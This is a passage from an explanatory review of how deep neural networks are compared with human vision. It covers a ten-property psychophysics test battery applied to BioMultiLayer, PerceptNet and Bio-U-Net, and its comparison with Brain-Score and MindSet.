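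After AlexNet's ordinary training on photographs, a linear classifier applied to its layers detected the path at most 68 per cent of the time. When Doshi and colleagues retrained the network on the task, the best layer reached 94 per cent. Maps of the pixels that influenced the decision followed the path in a late layer but not in an early one. Versions of AlexNet whose fifth-layer units cover only 11 to 33 pixels scored between 52 and 71 per cent from that layer, compared with 89 per cent for the standard network. The gradual growth of receptive fields seems to explain much of the network's ability to detect the path.

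The researchers then tested whether the network resembles people. Seventy-eight participants saw two images in succession and chose the one with the path. Because the network has no noise, the researchers measured how easy each pair was for it by the difference between its "path present" responses to the two images. For a network trained on paths of all curvatures, this measure correlated only weakly (0.19) with how easy the pairs were for people, and the network was too good at sharply curved paths. A network trained only on gentle curves, with 20 degrees between neighbouring patches, reached a correlation of 0.77, close to the maximum of 0.79 that the consistency of the human data allows.

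AlexNet's success shows that the task does not require feedback, but the human brain may still use it, just as the owl and the gerbil locate sounds in different ways. Doshi and colleagues compared 16 curvatures from 0 to 30 degrees and chose the one that best matched the human data, so the figure of 20 degrees is in effect a fitted parameter and needs confirmation. Read-outs from other layers gave a similar best value, but new participants and new images would be a better test.

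Psychophysics can also come second, as a check on what a physiologist thinks a unit represents. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) ran a million photographs through several networks and, for each channel of a late layer, took the 48 that excited it most and the 48 that excited it least. Participants saw 24 photographs from one extreme and had to pick which of two groups matched them, the other 24 from that extreme or 24 from the opposite one. One of the networks was untrained, which gives a baseline for how often people find a common theme without any learning in the network. A correct match shows that people can see what a channel's photographs from one extreme have in common, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

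## Ten tests of early vision applied to three networks

The studies of liquids and contours each concern a single judgement, so they cannot be used to compare networks across many aspects of vision. Vila-Tomás and colleagues propose the Decalogue, a fixed set of tests covering ten properties of early vision, the processing between the retina and V1. Their software, online since 2022, generates the test images, and the user chooses the layer and read-out.

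### The ten properties and their images

Two tests concern colour. One measures spectral sensitivity for brightness and for the red-green and yellow-blue channels. The other measures how responses to brightness and colour level off as the stimulus gets stronger, and how they shift when the background changes. Four tests of contrast cover the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) for luminance, the CSFs for colour, how responses level off as patterns get stronger, and how those responses are ordered across spatial frequencies. One test looks for receptive fields like those of neurons in early vision. The last three concern masking, in which a background pattern weakens the response to a test pattern. In people, masking gets stronger as the background's contrast rises, and as its spatial frequency or orientation gets closer to that of the test pattern.

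The group chose these properties partly because they describe which information early vision keeps and which it discards. Engineers have used them for decades, with little further adjustment, to build competitive image and video compression. The group also chose them because people can see most of the effects in the test images. For example, on a dark background, equal steps in luminance look larger between dim squares than between bright ones. On a lighter background, the same squares look darker, and the steps look largest near the background's luminance, an effect called crispening. A user can therefore sketch the shape of a humanlike response curve before testing any network.

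The software converts physical quantities into pixel values for a standard screen. In the brightness test, for example, the squares range from 0.5 to 120 candelas per square metre and the backgrounds from 1 to 160. Ordinary digital images cover a limited range of light levels, and Vila-Tomás and colleagues note that networks trained on them may never develop some of the adaptation people show. A failure on these tests may therefore result from the training images rather than the architecture.

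### From a masked pattern to a score

In the test of masking by contrast, the target is a patch of filtered noise with a spatial frequency of 3 cycles per degree. The patch lies on background noise of the same frequency and orientation. The experimenter raises the contrast of the patch in steps from zero, then repeats the series with stronger and stronger backgrounds, up to a contrast of 0.3. Each image has 128 by 128 pixels and represents two degrees of visual angle. The visibility of the patch is the Euclidean distance

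V(c, m) = ‖ r(c, m) − r(0, m) ‖,

where r is the list of the network's responses, c is the contrast of the patch and m is the contrast of the background. Plotting V against c gives one curve for each background. For people, the curve without a background is the highest, and the curves get lower as the background gets stronger.

One of the score's two parts is the Pearson correlation between the network's curve without a background and the measured human curve. The group can calculate this for about 70 per cent of the tests. Pearson correlation is unaffected by overall scale, so wherever possible the group calculates it for several related curves at once. A network then scores lower if its colour responses are too large relative to its luminance responses.

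For the masked curves, the published human data are too sparse, but the correct order is known. The group scores the order by Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (pairs in the human order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs.

Two made-up units show how this works. One has a saturating response, x/(0.1 + x), and the other an expanding response, x², where x is the total contrast. For simplicity, x is the sum of the patch's contrast, which is 0.1, and the background's contrast.

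| Background contrast | Visibility, saturating unit | Visibility, expanding unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The saturating unit puts all six pairs in the human order, so τ = 1, and the expanding unit reverses all six, so τ = −1. If only two neighbouring values in the human order were swapped, τ would be (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

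Both correlations can be high even when the effect being tested is weak or absent. A unit with visibilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.47 would also have τ = 1, although the background hardly affects it. Pearson correlation has a similar weakness as a measure of shape. At contrasts of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a straight line has a correlation of 0.93 with the saturating curve, and even the expanding curve reaches 0.79. A network can therefore score well on saturation for a single curve without saturating. Vila-Tomás and colleagues point to their own results for PerceptNet, whose red-green curves are in the right order but nearly straight instead of S-shaped. They advise users always to look at the curves as well as the scores.

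### Three networks and their results

The three networks are those the group used to compare read-outs of contrast sensitivity. BioMultiLayer has four stages, each a set of linear filters followed by divisive normalisation, which divides each unit's response by a measure of its neighbours' activity. Its designers took the filters from vision research and adjusted the normalisation to fit human judgements. PerceptNet and the encoder of Bio-U-Net have a similar architecture but learned both their filters and their normalisation. PerceptNet was trained on ratings of distorted images, and Bio-U-Net was trained to label scenes.

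On a scale from −1 to 1, BioMultiLayer averaged 0.68 ± 0.14, PerceptNet 0.26 ± 0.26 and Bio-U-Net 0.20 ± 0.34. The group compared the scores with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which are sensitive to any difference between two distributions. BioMultiLayer differed significantly from PerceptNet (p = 0.008) and from Bio-U-Net (p = 0.007), but PerceptNet and Bio-U-Net did not differ significantly (p = 0.26).

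Vila-Tomás and colleagues also judged by eye whether each result was humanlike. When they judged a property more than once, for example at two layers, the table gives each verdict.

| Property | BioMultiLayer | PerceptNet | Bio-U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spectral sensitivity | partly, yes | no, partly | no, no |
| 2. Saturation of brightness and colour | yes, partly | partly, partly | no, partly |
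| 3. Luminance CSF | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Colour CSFs | yes | partly | no |
| 5. Receptive fields | yes, yes, yes | no, partly, partly | no, no, partly |
| 6. Saturation with contrast | yes, yes | no, no | no, yes |
| 7. Order across frequencies | yes | no | partly |
| 8. Masking by contrast | yes | no | partly |
| 9. Masking by frequency | partly | no | no |
| 10. Masking by orientation | partly | no | no |

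In the contrast masking test, PerceptNet behaves like the expanding unit above. At 3 cycles per degree, stronger backgrounds increase its response to the patch. Bio-U-Net shows humanlike masking at 3 cycles per degree, but at 12 its response to the patch increases as the background gets stronger.

BioMultiLayer's results depend on the layer. Its spectral sensitivities are humanlike in the first layer but clearly altered in the fourth. Crispening, a feature of human brightness perception, appears in the fourth layer but not the first. No single layer is right for measuring both properties, which is a problem when testing a network whose layers have no intended counterparts in the visual system.

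### Receptive fields measured in two ways

Receptive fields allow the most direct comparison between the two approaches because the group measured them by both a psychophysical and a physiological method. The psychophysical method comes from an experiment that Colin Blakemore and Fergus Campbell published in 1969. After people look at a high-contrast grating for some time, they temporarily become less sensitive to gratings with stripes of similar width, but their sensitivity to much finer or coarser ones hardly changes. Blakemore and Campbell inferred that human vision contains separate groups of neurons tuned to different spatial frequencies. The width of the dip in the CSF gives an estimate of how narrowly these neurons are tuned.

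The three networks process every image separately and keep no trace of the one before. A literal replication, with the adapting grating first and the test afterwards, would therefore find no change in any of them. The group instead placed the test pattern on top of a background with a frequency of 3, 6 or 12 cycles per degree and calculated

A(f) = sensitivity at frequency f with the background / sensitivity at f without it.

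A narrow dip around the background's frequency is evidence of narrowly tuned units. This change makes the experiment workable, but it replaces adaptation over time with masking.

In the physiological method, the experimenter shows a single point of light or colour at one position after another and records a unit's response to each. If a linear unit has weights of −1, 2 and −1 at three neighbouring positions, its responses to points there are the same three numbers, so the map of responses is the receptive field.

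| Network | Inferred from backgrounds | Recorded with points, earlier layers | Recorded with points, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMultiLayer | Narrow bands, wider at higher frequencies | Centre-surround fields for luminance, red-green and yellow-blue | Oriented filters of several sizes |
| PerceptNet | Very broad bands | Separate luminance, red-green and yellow-blue responses | Oriented filters of one size, with colour spread across all of them |
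| Bio-U-Net | Not humanlike | Centre-surround fields without clear colour preferences | Large fields without clear stripes or colour preferences |

A unit with a centre-surround field responds in opposite ways to light in the middle of the field and light in the surrounding part. Many neurons between the eye and the cortex do the same. Oriented filters resemble neurons in V1.

In BioMultiLayer the two methods agree because of the network's design. Each filter in its fourth stage responds to a narrow range of frequencies, and neighbours tuned to similar frequencies contribute to its normalisation. A background of 6 cycles per degree therefore mostly weakens the units that respond to a test of the same frequency.

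The methods agree only in part for PerceptNet. Every background weakens its responses to patterns of all frequencies, so an experimenter with only these curves would infer only that its units are very broadly tuned. The point recordings explain some of this breadth, since filters of a single size can't divide spatial frequency into separate bands. They also show a preference for orientation in the last layer and separate colour responses in an early one. The background experiment could not have revealed either, because it varied only the spatial frequency of luminance patterns.

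Neither method finds humanlike tuning in the later layers of Bio-U-Net. The points show centre-surround fields in the early layers, but the background method, applied to the whole network, shows no sign of them.

The descriptions of these curves are less certain than the judgments of whether they are human-like. In a 2025 preprint, Vila-Tomás and colleagues described PerceptNet's result as evidence of filters tuned only to low frequencies, with strong attenuation of fine patterns. The published article describes broad attenuation at all frequencies. Both versions call the result non-human, but they differ on what PerceptNet's units respond to.

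### How normalisation affects the inferred fields

The background method depends on how units interact as well as on their receptive fields. This can be shown with three made-up networks that have the same two units, one responding only to patterns of 3 cycles per degree and the other only to patterns of 12. The first network is linear. In the second, each unit normalises itself, so its response is x/(0.1 + x), where x is the contrast at its own frequency. In the third, the denominator contains the contrasts at both frequencies. The background is at 3 cycles per degree, and both it and the test have a contrast of 0.1.

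| Network | Sensitivity left at 3 cycles per degree | Sensitivity left at 12 cycles per degree | Likely inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 100% | No tuned units |
| Each unit normalises itself | 33% | 100% | Narrow tuning |
| Both units share the normalisation | 33% | 75% | Broad tuning |

Only the second inference is right, although the tuning is the same in all three networks. In the linear network, the background adds the same amount to the response with and without the test, so it cancels out of the difference. In the network with shared normalisation, a background that excites one unit also weakens the other. Weak points on a blank field would give the correct receptive fields in all three cases, because they hardly change the denominator.

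Vila-Tomás and colleagues acknowledge that the background method works only if a network also has humanlike contrast responses and masking, properties 6 to 10. PerceptNet fails all five, so its broad curves are poor evidence about its receptive fields. They are still good evidence about its behaviour, because an unrelated background changes how strongly the network responds to a pattern. An experimenter should use points to measure the filter, but also needs backgrounds to predict responses in a cluttered image.

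The group mentions a third method, reverse correlation, that both physiologists and psychophysicists use. The experimenter shows many images of random noise and averages them, giving more weight to those that produce a strong response. Pixels that affect the response stand out in the average, while the others cancel. The response can be a unit's activity or an observer's yes or no, so the same images could be used for both measurements. Machine learning researchers still seldom use this method.

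### Changing one parameter to correct a curve

The battery is also meant to help researchers repair a model. In BioMultiLayer's first layer, responses to colours on a grey background rose too sharply close to grey and then flattened too early. The layer's normalisation has the general form

y_i = K_i · |x_i| / (b_i + Σ_j H_ij · |x_j|),

where x_i is a unit's input, y_i is its output, K_i is a scale factor and H_ij is the influence of neighbour j. The constant b_i determines how much the neighbours matter. If it is large, they barely change the denominator and the response is nearly linear.

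A unit that normalises only itself has the response y = x/(b + x). With b = 2, a colour step of 5 produces a response of 0.71 and a step of 20 produces 0.91, so the smaller response is 79 per cent of the larger. With b = 20, the responses are 0.20 and 0.50, and the ratio is 40 per cent. For a linear unit, it would be 25 per cent.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues tried both lowering and raising b_i. One change sharpened the curves and reduced their correlation with human data, while the other smoothed them and increased it. This supports their claim that a wrong curve can suggest a specific correction, which an overall score could not. But the first layer feeds every later layer, so the same change could harm masking or contrast sensitivity. The group reports its effect only on the colour responses, and the other nine tests need repeating before anyone can call the model repaired. A researcher who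 adjusts a model this way also needs new human data to evaluate it, because the battery was used to fit it.

The repair was easy because BioMultiLayer has few parameters, each with a known role. Vila-Tomás and colleagues accept that other networks may be harder to repair, and suggest changing the architecture, the training goal or the training images instead. For example, a segmentation network with divisive normalisation enhances the contrast of foggy street scenes even if it was trained only on images from clear days. A network without normalisation can learn to do this, to a lesser degree, if its training includes foggy images.

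### How much the ranking establishes

BioMultiLayer did best on the tests, but its designers had used some of the tested facts to build it. For this reason, Vila-Tomás and colleagues say that its success on spectral sensitivity and receptive fields is unsurprising. The same concern applies to masking, because the designers also used facts about contrast masking to tune the fourth stage. The CSFs are better evidence, since nobody had fitted the model to them directly. Even with vision science built in, BioMultiLayer had only partial success on masking by frequency and by orientation.

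The comparison between PerceptNet and Bio-U-Net is fairer in one respect, because their encoders have the same kind of architecture and differ mainly in training. The group ranks PerceptNet as more humanlike and attributes this to its training on human ratings. The scores provide little support for that ranking because the difference of 0.06 was not significant.

The order also depends on which properties the average includes. If each "yes" in the table of verdicts counts as 1, each "partly" as 0.5 and each "no" as 0, PerceptNet averages 0.26 and Bio-U-Net 0.19. Without the luminance CSF, PerceptNet falls to 0.18 and Bio-U-Net rises to 0.21. PerceptNet does better on colour, sensitivity and receptive fields, and Bio-U-Net does better on three of the properties that concern stronger contrasts. BioMultiLayer stays far ahead, at 0.85 with the luminance CSF and 0.83 without it.

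Vila-Tomás and colleagues make the same criticism of their own average. In the supplement, they repeatedly draw random selections of the scores (a bootstrap) to show how the choice affects the averages and how well they distinguish the models. The average also counts some scores more than once. Properties 8 to 10 share the same Pearson scores, because the group takes these from the curves without a background, which are the same in all three tests. The background method for receptive fields also depends on masking. The significance tests assume independent scores, so the p-values are probably too small, but BioMultiLayer leads by enough that it would probably still rank first.

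### Whether hue cancellation undermines the colour test

According to the published article, the red-green and yellow-blue sensitivities come from hue cancellation. Vila-Tomás and colleagues had themselves questioned that experiment in 2023, using a network that leaves its input unchanged. The tests therefore seem to include one that any network would pass.

The results don't fit this objection. One of PerceptNet's two colour channels was almost insensitive, and Bio-U-Net's curves were clearly non-human. BioMultiLayer's curves also changed between the first and fourth layers. Exact matches would give the same curves at both layers unless the layers in between lost colour information. This may be partly because the article also describes reading BioMultiLayer's channels directly, with their positive and negative signs. A channel read this way has an opponent curve only if it subtracts one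 colour signal from another, so the 2023 result does not apply to it.

The objection applies more strongly to the human standard, because the shape of Jameson and Hurvich's curves is poor evidence of how neurons code colour. A channel that differs from these curves may still resemble a real neuron, so the score measures agreement with an experiment, not with a known human channel. The group also uses Jameson and Hurvich's colour axes to create test patterns for other properties. This is less of a problem, because the axes can serve simply as coordinates, as long as the people who supplied the human data saw patterns of the same colours.

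In any case, the colour test can't explain the overall result. Even if the average contained just ten scores and the colour score were a perfect 1, removing it would lower BioMultiLayer's average only from 0.68 to 0.64.

### Brain-Score and the case for controlled experiments

Averaging correlations over many tests comes from Brain-Score, but Brain-Score's main benchmarks measure how well a network predicts brain activity or recognition errors for large sets of object images. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues criticised this approach in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). Researchers often cite three findings in favour of networks as models of vision: networks are the most accurate classifiers of photographs, and they best predict both the errors people make and brain responses to images. Bowers and his colleagues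 replied that the data behind these findings don't test which features produce the good predictions, so a network that has little in common with biological vision could make them too.

In a made-up example, a neuron responds with 1 to a cat's outline and 0 to an elephant's, while a network unit responds with 1 to fur and 0 to elephant skin. Their responses match on photographs of cats and elephants but are opposite on a cat with elephant skin or an elephant with fur. Only an experiment that separates outline from texture can tell the neuron and the unit apart. Biscione and colleagues cite a real case, in which Malhotra and Bowers found that Brain-Score's predictions for areas V4 and IT depend largely on the background of the scene, not on the object.

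In the published exchange that followed, nearly everyone agreed that psychology should help improve models of vision and that networks will remain important in that work. Bowers and colleagues objected to treating successful prediction as the main goal while playing down failures, but they rejected the charge that they wanted to abandon networks. They also thought it possible, but far from certain, that training on the right tasks and images would lead networks to biological solutions.

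The ten-property battery answers part of the criticism because its images vary one property at a time, which makes a failure on masking by orientation easier to interpret than a low correlation on photographs. But nine of the ten tests mainly compare networks with human judgements, and only the receptive-field test compares units directly with neurons. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that models should also match measured brain activity, because behaviour alone only loosely constrains a model's internal representations. The objection from Bowers and colleagues applies to that comparison too, so the brain recordings would also need to use images that vary the possible causes separately.

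### MindSet and the extension to twenty properties

Bowers and colleagues turned their criticism into a set of tests, MindSet, whose March 2026 version covers 30 psychological findings. It overlaps a little with the ten-property battery, for example in testing Weber's law, which states that the smallest noticeable change is a constant proportion of the starting value. Telling a 1-centimetre line from a 2-centimetre one is therefore as easy as telling 2 centimetres from 4. Most of the tests concern later stages of vision, such as grouping, size illusions and recognising objects from line drawings. In one, the experimenter flips the top half of an object's silhouette from left to right. This makes recognition much harder for people but typically has little effect on networks, which suggests that networks rely more on local details than people do.

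MindSet also differs in its read-outs from the battery, which measures distances between responses. Researchers using MindSet can choose between similarity measures, ordinary classification of unfamiliar images and trained decoders. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, a circle's apparent size depends on the size of the circles around it. To test for this, a researcher trains a decoder to estimate the central circle's size in scrambled displays that produce no illusion, then applies it to the intact figure. The decoder learns only from true sizes, so if its estimates shift in the same direction as people's, it can't have copied the error from them.

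Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the 30 experiments, mainly to demonstrate the method rather than to test the networks rigorously. They also report that Brain-Score has recently added several benchmarks with images from psychological experiments, including three that appear in MindSet. The criticism that Brain-Score ignores controlled experiments is therefore weaker in 2026 than in 2023. But according to Vila-Tomás and colleagues, Brain-Score still includes little of the basic psychophysics of colour, contrast and masking.

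They are now working with Bowers to extend their battery to 20 properties. Jesús Malo, who leads the Valencia group's work on the battery, presented the plan with Bowers in a 2024 talk in Bristol, and the January 2026 article describes the extension as ongoing. Doubling the number of properties would not fix the problem with the average, because the designers would still decide how many concern colour and how many concern masking. Reporting each property separately and including networks whose designers did not use vision science would help more, since those designers could not have built in a pass.
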